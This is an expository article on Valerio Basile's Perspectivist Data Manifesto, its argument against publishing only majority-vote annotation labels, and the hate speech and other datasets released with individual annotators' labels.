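# Valerio Basile and the Perspectivist Data Manifesto

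## Majority labels and Basile's case against them, up to 2020

The Perspectivist Data Manifesto is a short public call from 2021 that asks researchers who build datasets from human judgements to publish every judgement, not only the most common one. Valerio Basile, who wrote it with colleagues, is an associate professor at the University of Turin. He took his doctorate at Groningen and works on language resources and hate speech. The argument behind the manifesto dates from 2020 and concerns the routine machine learning practice of keeping only the majority label.

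### How a dataset gets its labels

A developer who wants a program to detect hateful posts usually collects thousands of posts, has people called annotators label each one as hateful or not, and trains a statistical model on part of the labelled data. The developer then tests the model on the rest.

The annotation procedure comes from linguistics. In *It’s the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, Basile (2020) describes its parts: a set of examples, guidelines that explain the phenomenon, a scheme that fixes the possible labels, and a group of annotators. Some annotators are experts, which in practice means linguists, activists, victims of hate speech and, quite often, the researchers' own students and friends. Others are workers on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Experts tend to label every example, while each crowd worker labels an unpredictable share, which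 leaves many gaps in the table of annotators against examples.

Several people label the same example, and the researchers then measure inter-annotator agreement. The crudest measure is the share of examples on which everybody gave the same label. The kappa statistics correct for agreement by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, Fleiss' kappa handles more, and Krippendorff's alpha can be used when some labels are missing. Researchers read a low value as a sign that the task is hard or the guidelines are unclear. They also treat the level of agreement as a rough ceiling on how well a machine could do.

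The team then aggregates the labels. Each example gets the label with the most votes, with some rule for ties, and some teams discuss disputed cases until they agree. This produces the gold standard, a single label per example that everyone who later uses the dataset treats as the truth. Once the file holds only the winning labels, nobody can tell a unanimous example from one that split four to two.

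Suppose six annotators label 100 posts, four from group A and two from group B. Members of a group always agree with each other, and the two groups disagree on every post. Majority vote then selects group A's label for every post, and a model that reproduces those labels scores 100% on the gold standard. The same model scores 100% against each annotator in group A and 0% against each in group B, an average of 67% across the six.

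The agreement statistics would not reveal this. On each post, 7 of the 15 possible pairs of annotators agree. If group A finds half of the posts hateful, chance agreement is 50% and Fleiss' kappa is about −0.07, close to what six people labeling at random would produce, even though each of the two groups is unanimous.

The average over annotators still favours the larger group, though. A model that always sided with group B would average 33%, so a developer who maximised the average would still side with group A. Weighting the two groups equally would give both models 50%. Which score is right depends on whether one wants to be fair to individuals or to groups, and on whether group B's labels are opinions or mistakes.

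### Earlier doubts about the single truth

Aroyo and Welty distrusted the single label before Basile did. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), they attacked seven "myths" of annotation, beginning with the belief that every example has one correct interpretation. Their material was mostly medical text, in which annotators named the relation between two marked terms in a sentence. In one example, the terms were a contrast agent for patients with kidney failure and a disease whose signs those patients showed. Some annotators chose "side effect" and others "cause", and both readings look reasonable. Aroyo and Welty argued that tighter guidelines remove such disagreement only by pushing people into choices they may not believe in.

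Their alternative, crowd truth, gives each sentence to many workers and keeps the counts of their answers. In their experiments, the spread of answers stabilised at about 15 workers per sentence. The counts form a vector with one dimension per relation, and the sentence's score for a given relation is the cosine between that vector and the relation. For example, a sentence scores 1 for a relation if all 13 workers picked it, and less if they were divided. The researchers' 2018 paper, *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, objects to majority vote in particular because it enforces consensus and hides the ambiguity in the data.

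Aroyo and Welty treated disagreement mainly as a sign that the sentence was vague, that the relation was hard to distinguish from a similar one, or that a worker was careless. In their scheme, a worker who repeatedly disagrees with the crowd and agrees with no one else counts as low quality. The two members of group B would probably pass that filter because they agree with each other, but a lone dissenter would not. Basile was concerned with another source of disagreement, the annotators' backgrounds, and his concern grew out of work on hate speech.

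### Polarization in hate speech data

Sohail Akhtar was then a doctoral student in Turin, advised by Basile and Viviana Patti. In *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2019) wanted to distinguish annotators who disagree without a clear pattern from those who split into opposed groups, since both can produce a low kappa. The distinction is useful in practice because racist "dog whistles" may go unnoticed by everyone except annotators from the targeted minority. Tsirmpas (2026) argues that measures of polarization suit such cases better than measures of agreement do.

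Akhtar, in *Perspective-aware Models for Hate Speech Detection towards Vulnerable Communities*, his thesis, sets out the calculation of their polarization index, or P-index. Start with the agreement *a* within any set of labels. It is the chi-squared statistic against an even split, divided by the number of labels. With two possible labels this reduces to the difference between the two counts, divided by their sum, squared. A unanimous set gets 1 and an evenly split set gets 0. (The formula as printed in the thesis subtracts this quantity from 1, but the worked examples beside it only come out right without the subtraction.) Then divide the annotators into groups and compute

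P = (average of *a* within the groups) × (1 − *a* over all annotators).

If all three annotators in one group answer "no" and all three in the other answer "yes", P is 1. If one group answers "yes", "yes" and "no" and the other answers "yes" three times, *a* is 0.11 in the first group, 1 in the second and 0.44 overall, so P is 0.31. For the six annotators in the earlier example, P would be 0.89 on every post, slightly below the maximum because the groups are unequal in size.

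In the team's pilot, three annotators of migrant and Muslim background and three Western researchers labelled 119 tweets. The mean P-index was 0.18 when the annotators were divided by background, compared with an average of 0.09 across the nine other ways of forming two groups of three. With so few annotators this is modest evidence, but it suggests that disagreement followed background. The pilot later grew into the Brexit dataset presented in *Whose Opinions Matter?* (Akhtar, Basile and Patti, 2021).

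Most datasets include no information about who the annotators were. For those, the team tried every division of the annotators into two groups and kept the one with the highest average P-index. They used 6,361 English tweets, labelled separately for sexism and racism, and 1,859 Italian tweets labelled for homophobia. They then deleted the most polarized tweets from the training data, duplicated the less polarized ones, and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier. They measured F1 on the hateful class, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful according to the test labels) with recall (the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags). On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 rose from 78.74 to 79.83 for sexism, from 18.40 to 29.74 for racism and from 19.02 to 33.67 for homophobia.

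The two large gains start from a very low base. Only 100 of the 6,361 tweets count as racist, so a test portion holds about 20, and the rise in recall from 11% to 20% means finding roughly two more. The team also did not run a comparison in which it duplicated tweets at random. The procedure is an unusual precursor to perspectivism, since it uses the individual labels to find the most contested tweets and discard them.

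The follow-up kept them. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020), in *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, divided the annotators in the same way, built a separate gold standard for each group by majority vote inside the group, and trained a separate classifier on each, using the language model BERT for English and its relative AlBERTo for Italian. They added an "inclusive" classifier that flags a tweet whenever at least one of the two group classifiers does. The F1 scores on the hateful class, averaged over five runs, were these:

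| Classifier | Sexism | Racism | Homophobia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all annotators | .756 | .312 | .273 |
| Group 1 | .752 | .488 | .355 |
| Group 2 | .802 | .419 | .262 |
| Inclusive | .778 | .542 | .367 |

The inclusive classifier beats the ordinary one on all three datasets. On sexism, however, the classifier for group 2 does better alone, although Basile later wrote that the inclusive one had worked better than all the others. The inclusive classifier also has a built-in advantage on sparse data because it flags a tweet if either group's classifier does. As the team acknowledged, this rule can only add flags, which helps where the ordinary classifier misses four racist tweets in five. Recall on racism rose from .194 to .612, while precision fell from .852 to .532. Lowering the ordinary classifier's threshold might have had a similar effect, but the study did not try it.

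It is also doubtful that the members of each group shared an outlook. A search for the most polarized division always returns one, even from random labels. If the members did share an outlook, agreement within the groups should be clearly higher than agreement overall, as it was in the pilot (0.54 in each group against 0.35 for all six). For racism, agreement was 0.22 and 0.25 within the groups against 0.23 overall, and for sexism it was 0.53 and 0.64 against 0.58. For homophobia, both groups were slightly above the overall figure, with 0.40 and 0.39 against 0.35. Where each group has only two members, any disagreement between them is also a tie, and the paper gives no rule for breaking it.

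The test labels seem to have come from a majority vote of all the annotators. If so, the study measured how well a model of one group's view predicts the majority's view, which is a poor way to evaluate a minority perspective. Basile addressed this problem in his own paper.

### The three propositions of 2020

Basile starts by defining a task as subjective if the judgement depends on something about the judge, and objective if it depends only on the thing judged. When annotators disagree about whether a word is a noun, they have usually read the rules differently or one of them has made a mistake. But two people may disagree about whether a joke is offensive even though both understood it perfectly. Basile argues that in such cases "all the opinions of the annotators are correct".

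1. Disagreeing labels that come from diverging opinions should count equally in the construction of a gold standard.
2. Creators of manually annotated datasets should always publish all the single annotations.
3. Researchers should test models of highly subjective phenomena on disaggregated data.

The first is the hardest to carry out, because it applies only to disagreement that comes from opinion, and labels do not show why an annotator chose them. Basile points out that agreement measures cannot help, because on a subjective task they combine difficulty and difference of opinion into one number. The third closes the gap in the hate speech studies. If the test set has only one label for each item, a model that has learned several perspectives must still give a single answer, and it is marked wrong whenever that answer differs from the majority's. Basile leaves open which metric should replace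 the old one.

The second proposition requires much less and is the one the manifesto later publicized. It covers every manually annotated dataset, subjective or not. Someone who rejects the other two can still accept it, since individual labels can be used to compute a majority but can't be recovered from one. Akhtar and his co-authors had already named the lack of datasets with individual labels as a limitation of their method.

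### The simulation

To support the third proposition, Basile built an artificial annotation task. Ten annotators, five in each of two groups, give one of two labels to 1,000 examples, each with 100 binary features. The difficulty setting raises the chance that an annotator picks the wrong label. The subjectivity setting is the chance that an example is "subjective", meaning that its label depends on the annotator's group. The features correlate with the labels, with 20% random noise, so a classifier should reach about 80% accuracy when both settings are zero. Basile varied each setting from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1 and ran each of the 25 combinations ten times.

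He scored the resulting datasets in two ways. In the first, he trained and tested a small neural network on the majority labels. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but the relation grew looser as subjectivity increased. In the second, he trained ten networks, one on each annotator's labels, tested each on labels from the same annotator, and averaged the ten accuracies. This time accuracy followed difficulty more clearly, and the plotted points lay in much narrower bands. Basile reports these results in plots, without correlation coefficients, and reads them as evidence that all the annotators' opinions matter for a fairer evaluation.

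That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Basile built the subjectivity into the simulation by making labels depend on group membership. The simulation therefore shows how two scoring methods behave if real annotators differ in this way, but not whether they do. He is fairly open about this, and presents the exercise as an illustration free of real-world noise.

The narrower bands are a separate problem, because an average of ten scores varies less than a single score, whatever the scores measure. If the ten scores were independent, averaging would shrink the spread by a factor of √10, to about a third. The networks see the same examples, so the scores are not independent and the reduction is smaller, but averaging must still account for some of the narrowing. Plotting the score of one randomly chosen annotator per run would have removed this effect.

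Voting also hides how difficult an example is. If each of ten annotators errs 20% of the time on an example with a right answer, at least six of them still choose that answer in about 97% of cases. Most of the errors are therefore missing from the majority labels but remain in the individual annotators' labels. So individual scores could track difficulty more closely than majority scores even if the annotators had no differences of opinion.

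The even split between the groups also matters, because if they give opposite labels on a subjective example and nobody errs, the vote is tied at five to five. The paper does not specify how ties were broken. At the highest setting, about 400 of the 1,000 examples would have a "majority" label that depended on the tie rule or on which annotators made mistakes. That alone might weaken the relation between accuracy and difficulty. This problem also differs from the one in the six-annotator example, where a majority outvotes a minority. A seven-to-three split would have come closer to Basile's worry.

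The second scoring method measures how predictable each annotator is, which is not what the 67% measured either. Each of Basile's ten networks had to match only one annotator's labels. If the method were applied to the six annotators and their 100 posts, everybody could score 100%, provided the posts contain enough for a network to learn from, because group B would have its own networks. Testing whether one model serves people who disagree requires comparing that model's answers with each annotator's labels.

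The six-annotator example supports publishing those labels even without the simulation. It shows that a model can score perfectly on a gold standard and still disagree with a third of the annotators on every item. Measuring how often real datasets come near that extreme requires those labels, which were often unavailable in 2020.

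## What the manifesto of 2021 asks for and who signed it

In 2021 Basile and a group of colleagues took one of his propositions, that dataset creators should always publish the individual labels, and turned it into a public call. Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, a survey of the field, summarise what the manifesto asks of researchers. Four of the survey's eight authors had put their own names to it. They list three requests:

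- Do not publish annotated language resources with aggregated labels only.
- Promote perspectivist methods to colleagues and in the footnotes of papers.
- Send in links to relevant literature and to public datasets with disaggregated annotations, meaning the labels of each annotator.

"Perspectivist" comes from perspectivism, the view that disagreement between annotators can carry information and belongs in the data.

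The word "only" makes the request about publication fairly mild. A team may still take a majority vote, train on the result and recommend it to others, provided it also releases the individual labels. It already needs those labels to count the votes, so most of the extra work is keeping them. The links were the start of a shared catalogue, which the organisers of a 2022 workshop hoped to extend, according to NLPerspectives' *Call for Papers (2022)*. The requests don't cover the annotators' age, origin or expertise, or prescribe a way to train a model.

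Lucy Havens of the University of Edinburgh, who also signed the manifesto, describes it differently. *Beyond Explanation* (Havens, Bach and colleagues, 2022) gives two action points: publish non-aggregated datasets, and avoid training models on aggregated ones. The second is much more demanding, because it would rule out any older dataset whose creators kept only the majority labels. Basile's own account supports the milder version. In the abstract of a February 2022 talk, which appears in APPIA's *The Perspectivist Approach to Natural Language Processing* (2022), he presents the manifesto as an effort to preserve disagreement in data, and treats using that disagreement in the rest of the process as a further step. All these accounts include the demand for publication.

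### The people behind it

The survey dates the manifesto to 2021 but gives no day or month. The manifesto was probably online by September of that year, because *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021), a preprint first posted that month, already refers to it.

The survey cites the manifesto under the 25 names listed as of 29 July 2022: V. Basile, T. Caselli, M. Guerini, A. T. Cignarella, M. Poesio, M. A. Stranisci, M. Sanguinetti, F. Cabitza, V. Patti, V. Rieser, L. Derczynski, A. A. Ravelli, G. Abercrombie, S. Tonelli, E. van Miltenburg, P. Rosso, J. Camacho-Collados, S. Dudy, L. P. Dinu, M. M. Manerba, C. M. Homan, L. Havens, S. Frenda, D. Ciucci and S. Markantonatou.

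Most of the signatories work on natural language processing, the computing field that deals with human language. Basile, Patti, Frenda and Cignarella belonged to the University of Turin, and Poesio to Queen Mary University of London. Hate speech is their most common shared interest. Going by the survey's bibliography, at least ten of the 25 had published on hateful, abusive or pejorative language by 2022. For example, Basile, Patti and Sanguinetti had reviewed hate speech datasets, Guerini and Tonelli had helped build a corpus of offensive tweets, and Rieser and Abercrombie had collected abuse that people direct at chatbots. Such work would give them reason to worry about outvoted minorities.

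Cabitza is a computer scientist who works on medical data. He held posts at the University of Milano-Bicocca and an orthopaedic hospital in Milan, and had studied how often doctors disagree about the same case. Ciucci had worked with him on training models on labels from several annotators.

Many researchers with similar views are not on the manifesto's list of 25 names. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021), presented at a workshop in August 2021, has eight authors, but only Basile and Poesio are on the list. The other six are Michael Fell, Tommaso Fornaciari, Dirk Hovy, Silviu Paun, Barbara Plank and Alexandra Uma. Hovy and Plank had been writing about annotator disagreement since at least 2014.

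The eight argued that testing a model against a single "ground truth" goes wrong when more than one answer is correct. Even when only one is correct, annotators still disagree, which makes it hard to decide what the test set should contain. They traced disagreement to the annotator, the data and the context, and objected to colleagues who wanted to minimise it by repairing datasets. Their argument is broader than Basile's 2020 proposition about testing, which concerned highly subjective tasks.

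### Weak and strong perspectivism

The manifesto leaves open what to do with individual labels after they are published. Basile, Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Fell took up that question in their preprint, and a revised version, *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023), appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference. "Ground truthing" is their name for the whole process of producing the labels that a model learns from. In both versions they call their recommendations "complementary" to the manifesto's. The recommendations to report on annotators in detail and to model their perspectives therefore come from this paper, and signing the manifesto did not commit anyone to either.

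The paper distinguishes two forms of perspectivism. Under weak perspectivism, researchers collect as many annotators and labels as they can, but may then reduce the labels to one per example, usually by some kind of vote. A meeting also counts as weak perspectivism if all the experts can express their views before the group settles on one position. Under strong perspectivism, researchers keep all the labels when they train or test the model.

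Neither form of perspectivism is the same as doing what the manifesto asks. A team could collect twenty labels per post, keep the majority label and delete the rest, which would be weakly perspectivist but is what the manifesto opposes. Another team could train on every label and keep the data private. A third could publish every label but use only the majority label in its own work. The survey by Frenda and colleagues defines weak perspectivism as collecting and analyzing disaggregated labels, without mentioning a final vote, which brings it closer to the manifesto.

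The preprint offers an "intersubjectivity spectrum" to help a team choose between the two. It runs from phenomena that nearly everybody labels alike to those on which annotators rarely agree. Basile and his co-authors regard complete objectivity and complete subjectivity as abstractions. This softens the division between subjective and objective tasks that Basile had drawn in 2020, but it also reintroduces a problem he had pointed out himself, which is that agreement can be low either because people hold different opinions or because the task is hard. The preprint cites a study in which kappa for grading ovarian cancer slides was only 0.25, although few people would consider the grade of a tumour a matter of opinion.

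### Training on all the labels

The paper describes four main ways to train a model when annotators disagree about a label, for example when four call a post hateful and two call it harmless.

**Repeating or weighting examples.** The developer puts six copies of the post into the training set, four labeled "hateful" and two labeled "harmless". Using one copy with each label, weighted 4/6 and 2/6, has the same effect. Ordinary training software can handle this without changes. Because the labels differ, the model does best by giving "hateful" a probability of about 67%.

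**Soft losses.** Here the post appears once, and its label is the distribution itself: 67% hateful, 33% harmless. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. If *q* is the probability the model gives to "hateful", a common soft loss is

−(2/3) ln *q* − (1/3) ln(1 − *q*).

With the majority label, the loss would be −ln *q*. The two reward different behaviour:

| Predicted probability of "hateful" | Loss with the majority label | Soft loss |
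|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 |

The majority label pushes the model towards certainty. The soft loss is lowest at two thirds and punishes near-certainty heavily.

With this loss, repetition and soft labels are nearly equivalent. The ordinary losses on the six copies add up to exactly six times the soft loss. The methods differ when some posts have more annotators than others, because repetition then gives those posts more influence unless the developer corrects the weights. It is therefore odd that the preprint's table lists repetition under weak perspectivism and soft losses under strong, especially since repetition is described in the text as the easiest way to carry out the strong form.

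Both methods also discard information about who chose which label. If the same two people dissent on every post, the model learns only that about a third of annotators will disagree, and it could not reproduce the dissenters' view.

A multi-task model keeps track of who gave each label and learns to predict all the annotators' labels jointly. One large part, shared by all annotators, turns the post into a list of numbers, and a small separate output layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's label. During training, the developer compares each prediction with the label the annotator gave, skips anyone who did not label the post, and adjusts both the output layers and the shared part. In the earlier example of six annotators in two groups that disagree on every post, such a model could in principle match everybody. But a new user has no output layer, so the developer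 must still choose whose prediction to show, or combine the predictions.

To build an ensemble, the developer draws several datasets from the full table, for instance one per annotator or group of annotators, trains a separate model on each and combines the predictions. The two group classifiers that Akhtar, Basile and Patti trained in 2020 were a small ensemble, and their "inclusive" rule was one way of combining them. Each model learns only from its own dataset, so an annotator with only fifty labels gets a model trained on fifty examples, whereas the multi-task model can learn the language of the posts from everyone's data.

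According to the preprint, machine learning researchers usually assume that a model trained on majority labels predicts better than a vote among models trained on individual annotators. The preprint calls for a test of this assumption. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran soon ran a similar test for hate speech and emotion, taking the vote after prediction instead of before training. Frenda and colleagues report that the multi-task version performed better and gave better estimates of its uncertainty.

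Some of the evidence for strong perspectivism is weaker than the rest. Cabitza and colleagues also cite the 2020 hate speech study as a sign that individual labels improve prediction, but some of its gains may have come from a combining rule that can only add flags. They acknowledge that using several annotators per example is expensive, particularly when the annotators are doctors, that standard methods often need adapting, and that it is harder to check whether a model works without a single set of right answers.

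### Twelve annotators and thirteen radiologists

The first recommendation is that annotators should be able to choose several labels or none, and to object that the available labels do not fit. Annotators should also differ in origin, culture and expertise. Teams should record how confident each annotator was in each label, and how difficult, rare or important the case seemed. A published dataset should come with the number of annotators, their profession, experience and pay, the instructions for quality control, the time the work took, the level of agreement and the method of aggregation.

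The most specific advice is to use at least 12 annotators when there are two possible labels, so that statistically significant majorities can emerge. If six annotators chose labels by tossing a coin, only a unanimous vote would be rare enough to pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. With 12, a vote of 10 to 2 passes, since a split at least that lopsided would happen about 4% of the time. A vote of 9 to 3 does not, at about 15%. Twelve is the smallest panel in which a majority with two dissenters passes.

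This rule is sensible for anyone who wants a reliable majority, but it has less to do with perspectivism than one might expect. A significant majority can still outvote a minority whose members agree with one another, and for that minority it matters more who the 12 are. The Perspectivist Data Manifesto partly addresses this by suggesting that researchers look for the "largest coherent minorities", groups of annotators who agree with one another on particular parts of the dataset.

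Their main medical example comes from an earlier study by Cabitza and others, in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images. Agreement was fairly high, with an average alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet no radiologist agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases, so even the closest differed from it on about 47 images. Cabitza and colleagues take this to mean that the majority labels represented everyone poorly, or captured the judgement of very few.

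The 89% figure fits the perspectivist explanation, but it fits equally well with the assumption that every image has one right diagnosis, which experts sometimes miss. If each of the 13 experts found that diagnosis 85% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right in about 99.9% of cases, and each expert would agree with it about 85% of the time. No expert would come near perfect agreement with the majority, because the majority would be more accurate than any of them.

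Real radiologists do not err independently. Most of them may miss the same subtle fracture, and the paper mentions cases so complex that the real experts are a minority. In such cases the individual labels would be worth having even though there is only one right answer. The agreement figures alone cannot show how often this happened among the 427 images. That would require comparing the votes with better evidence about the patients, such as the findings of a later operation.

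The authors also cite a somewhat more telling study, in which annotators disagreed in over half of cases when identifying Parkinson's disease, and structured group discussion did not remove all the disagreement. Discussion should correct slips of attention, so the remaining disagreement probably has another cause, which could be insufficient evidence rather than a difference of perspective.

### Mistakes and fixed policies

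If some dissenting labels are wrong, a model that learns from every label will learn the mistakes too. Cabitza and colleagues accept this, and their list of open problems includes developing models that can separate subjectivity from error and a theory of when this is possible.

Researchers can partly separate annotators' mistakes from real disagreement. Haralabopoulos and others, whose method Frenda and colleagues describe, mixed items with known answers into a subjective task and judged the annotators only on those items. Somebody who fails the easy items is probably careless, while somebody who passes them and still dissents elsewhere may well have a different view. Frenda and colleagues also point to checks on whether annotators stay consistent over time. On a two-way choice, a person who clicks at random will repeat the same label only about half the time, and a person with a settled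 opinion should do much better. Both checks can miss an annotator who has misunderstood one rule, because that person can be perfectly consistent and will pass every test item that does not involve the rule.

Annotation errors are a much bigger problem for strong perspectivism than for the manifesto. A soft label of 67% is misleading if the two dissenters misread the post. Publishing each annotator's labels, as the manifesto asks, avoids this problem because anyone can still compute the majority. It also makes mistakes easier to find, since neither of the checks above works on a file of majority labels.

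*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) raises a different difficulty. It distinguishes descriptive annotation, which encourages annotators to apply their own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which discourages this so that the dataset expresses one chosen belief. Suppose a social media company wants a model that enforces its written policy on hate speech. An annotator who finds the policy too strict should still apply it. A dissenting label here suggests that a rule is unclear or that the annotator didn't follow it, and a model trained to preserve the dissent would enforce the policy less faithfully.

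This limits strong perspectivism, but Röttger and colleagues see advantages in both approaches and declare neither superior. One of them, Dirk Hovy, had even written with Basile on evaluation the year before. A fixed policy gives a definite answer to the question that Cabitza and colleagues want researchers to ask, "whose opinion is the model relying on in its prediction?" The model relies on the opinion of whoever wrote the policy.

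Röttger and colleagues most sharply criticize datasets whose creators never chose between the two approaches. In such a dataset, some annotators may have followed the guidelines while others followed their own feelings. Publishing every label, as the manifesto asks, would show that these annotators disagreed, but a later user would also need to know what instructions the annotators were given to interpret the disagreement.

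## The datasets gathered through the manifesto, 2022 to 2024

For about six months in 2022, readers answered the manifesto's request for papers and datasets, mainly by email and on Twitter, recommending their own work or that of colleagues. Frenda and colleagues used these recommendations in their survey. They also took datasets from two shared tasks, competitions in which teams build models for the same data, and read 15 papers from a 2022 workshop on perspectivism. They collected 40 publications and kept 37.

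A dataset qualified as long as its creators had released the individual labels, whatever their reasons. The survey's dataset table therefore includes work much older than the manifesto, such as a 2014 corpus of tweets labelled with parts of speech.

The survey's table is the best documented record of the catalogue, but it differs from the list on the manifesto's site. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) compiled an overview of 30 datasets and marked the seven that the site listed in June 2022. Five of these also appear in the survey's table. The two missing from it are a corpus for finding names in tweets and a set of tweets about jobs and well-being. The site may have listed more datasets, since Plank marked only those in her own overview.

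Six of the seven datasets, all except Measuring Hate Speech, have at least one creator among the manifesto's 25 signatories. In mid-2022, the list therefore mostly showed that the signatories followed their own recommendations, and was weak evidence that the manifesto had changed what anyone else did.

### Twenty-one datasets

The survey's table has 21 entries. Eleven concern hate speech, misogyny, toxic comments or other undesirable language, where annotators' own views probably matter most. The other ten cover humour, the concreteness of expressions, word classes, what phrases refer to, inferences from verbs, arguments in dialogue, Danish book reviews, questions about pictures, and two collections of images. Seventeen of the 21 are wholly or partly in English.

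According to the table, anyone can download 14 of the datasets, six are available on request, and the Danish book reviews are not available. This may understate public access, because Plank gives public links for five of the six listed as "on request". The annotator numbers are also not directly comparable, because the table gives the whole pool of 11,143 people for Measuring Hate Speech, but for the questions about pictures it gives the ten people who answered each one.

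Seven entries include annotator information:

| Dataset | Recorded about the annotators | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit hate speech | Origin | Open |
| ArMIS (misogyny in Arabic tweets) | Religious belief | Open |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Various | Open |
| Jigsaw specialized rater pools | Social identities | Open |
| ToxCR (toxic comments) | Various | On request |
| Danish book reviews | Gender | Not available |
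| MegaVeridicality (inferences from verbs) | Whether English is their native language | Open |

One of the 21 datasets, from a study of English verbs, includes the annotators' native language, which is useful for that study but reveals little about a person's outlook. Only four others include social information about the annotators in the download.

### The Brexit tweets

The Brexit dataset comes closest to the case that worried Basile in 2020, in which a vote can erase the shared view of a small group. Akhtar and colleagues searched about five million tweets with the hashtag #Brexit, posted around the referendum of June 2016, for words connected with immigration, Islam and xenophobia. They drew 1,120 tweets at random from the results. Six volunteers labelled each tweet for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes. The "target" group was three first- or second-generation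 immigrants of Muslim background, and the "control" group was three researchers with a Western background. Both groups followed the same guidelines.

On hate speech, kappa was 0.52 to 0.66 for pairs of annotators within the target group, 0.41 to 0.45 for pairs within the control group, and only 0.20 to 0.28 for pairs with one member from each. On 62 tweets, all three members of the target group saw hate and all three members of the control group did not. The reverse never happened. Only 13 tweets were called hateful by all six annotators.

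A majority vote cannot settle a three-to-three split. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, their account of the competition that first made the data available, that they assigned tied labels at random. On average, this would label about 31 of the 62 tied tweets "hateful". This matters because Akhtar and colleagues count only 106 hateful tweets in the whole dataset.

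The other labels were less one-sided. The groups split completely on the offensiveness of 50 tweets, and the target group took offence at 49 of them. They split completely on stereotypes in 12 tweets, and the target group saw the stereotype in seven. Dividing the six annotators another way produced slightly more polarized groups on stereotypes than dividing them by background.

Each group had only three people, so these results can't be generalised to Muslim immigrants or to Western researchers. The groups also differed in experience as well as background, since the control group had done linguistic annotation before and the target group were students. Experience might make people apply a definition of hate speech more narrowly. The individual labels show that the groups differed consistently, but not what caused the difference.

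### Strict annotators and separate pools

Measuring Hate Speech is much larger, with 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Sachdeva and others, whose work Frenda and colleagues describe, used the individual labels to place comments on a continuous scale. Their method comes from Rasch measurement theory, a family of statistical models best known from educational testing, where it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the student. For hate speech, a simple version would separate the hatefulness of a comment, *h*, from the strictness of an annotator, *s*:

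probability of "hateful" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*h* + *s*)).

A strict annotator with *s* = 1 calls a comment with *h* = 0 hateful 73% of the time, and a lenient one with *s* = −1 does so 27% of the time. If three strict annotators label the comment, the majority label has an 82% chance of being "hateful", compared with 18% for three lenient ones. The majority label hides this effect of which annotators were assigned by chance, but a model trained on each person's labels across many comments can correct for it.

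The correction assumes that annotators differ mainly in where they draw the line. That seems reasonable for hate speech in the Brexit data, where the target group was always the stricter one when the two groups split completely. It would fail for the six annotators in the earlier example, whose two groups disagree on every post. Each group calls half of the posts hateful, so the model would estimate that they are equally strict and treat the smaller group's labels as noise. The correction improves aggregation, but it does not by itself preserve perspectives, because it still produces one score per comment.

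A dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online toxicity, compares groups more directly. Goyal and others hired crowd workers who identified as African American, as LGBTQ or as neither, and had them label 25,500 news comments for insults, threats and other kinds of toxicity. The dataset records each label with the annotator's identity. Suppose a comment gets the same number of labels from each group, and all the LGBTQ annotators but no others find it toxic. The majority label would be "not toxic", and even a published share of 33% would not show that the minority all came from one group.

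Goyal and others found that labels varied significantly with annotators' identity, and that knowing an annotator's identity helped predict the label. The survey does not give the size of the difference, and even a small one can be statistically significant in a dataset this large.

### What individual labels cannot answer alone

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four amounts of information that dataset creators may release. The 62 split tweets in the Brexit data show what each adds:

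| What the creators release | What a user can learn about the 62 tweets |
|---|---|
| One label per tweet | A label that depends on the tie rule |
| The share of annotators behind each label | The annotators split evenly |
| Each annotator's labels, without names | The same three people saw hate every time |
| Those labels with annotator information | The three were immigrants of Muslim background |

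Researchers can use anonymous individual labels to train perspectivist models or check for careless annotators. But they can't tell from the labels alone whether the people a comment attacks read it differently from others, or whether the annotators resemble the people who will use the model.

The MultiDomain Agreement dataset contains tweets about Black Lives Matter, the 2020 US election and Covid-19, with five labels per tweet from a pool of more than 800 crowd workers. The labels split three to two on almost 30% of the tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues identify each worker only by a number, so users can't check whether the splits on election tweets follow party lines.

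Missing information about annotators also limits later work. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) used the language model Llama 2 to imitate annotators of the Brexit tweets and of ConvAbuse, a collection of conversations in which users sometimes abuse a chatbot. The researchers gave the model descriptions of the annotators, but could include only what the datasets' creators had recorded.

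Even when information about annotators is recorded, it may not be enough to separate the possible causes of their disagreement. According to Leonardelli and colleagues, the three annotators of ArMIS were a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman. Because the only man is also the only conservative, nobody can tell from the labels whether gender or politics explains his dissent. In their survey, Frenda and colleagues attribute the disagreement to religious belief. More annotators, including men and women of each political view, would help.

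### Whose views the majority label loses

Prabhakaran and colleagues tested how evenly majority labels represent individual annotators. They used three datasets: 27,665 posts labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, 14,071 texts labelled as positive or negative by 1,481 annotators, and 58,011 texts labelled for emotions by 82 annotators. They used six emotions from the last dataset, which made eight tasks in total. They computed Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same texts.

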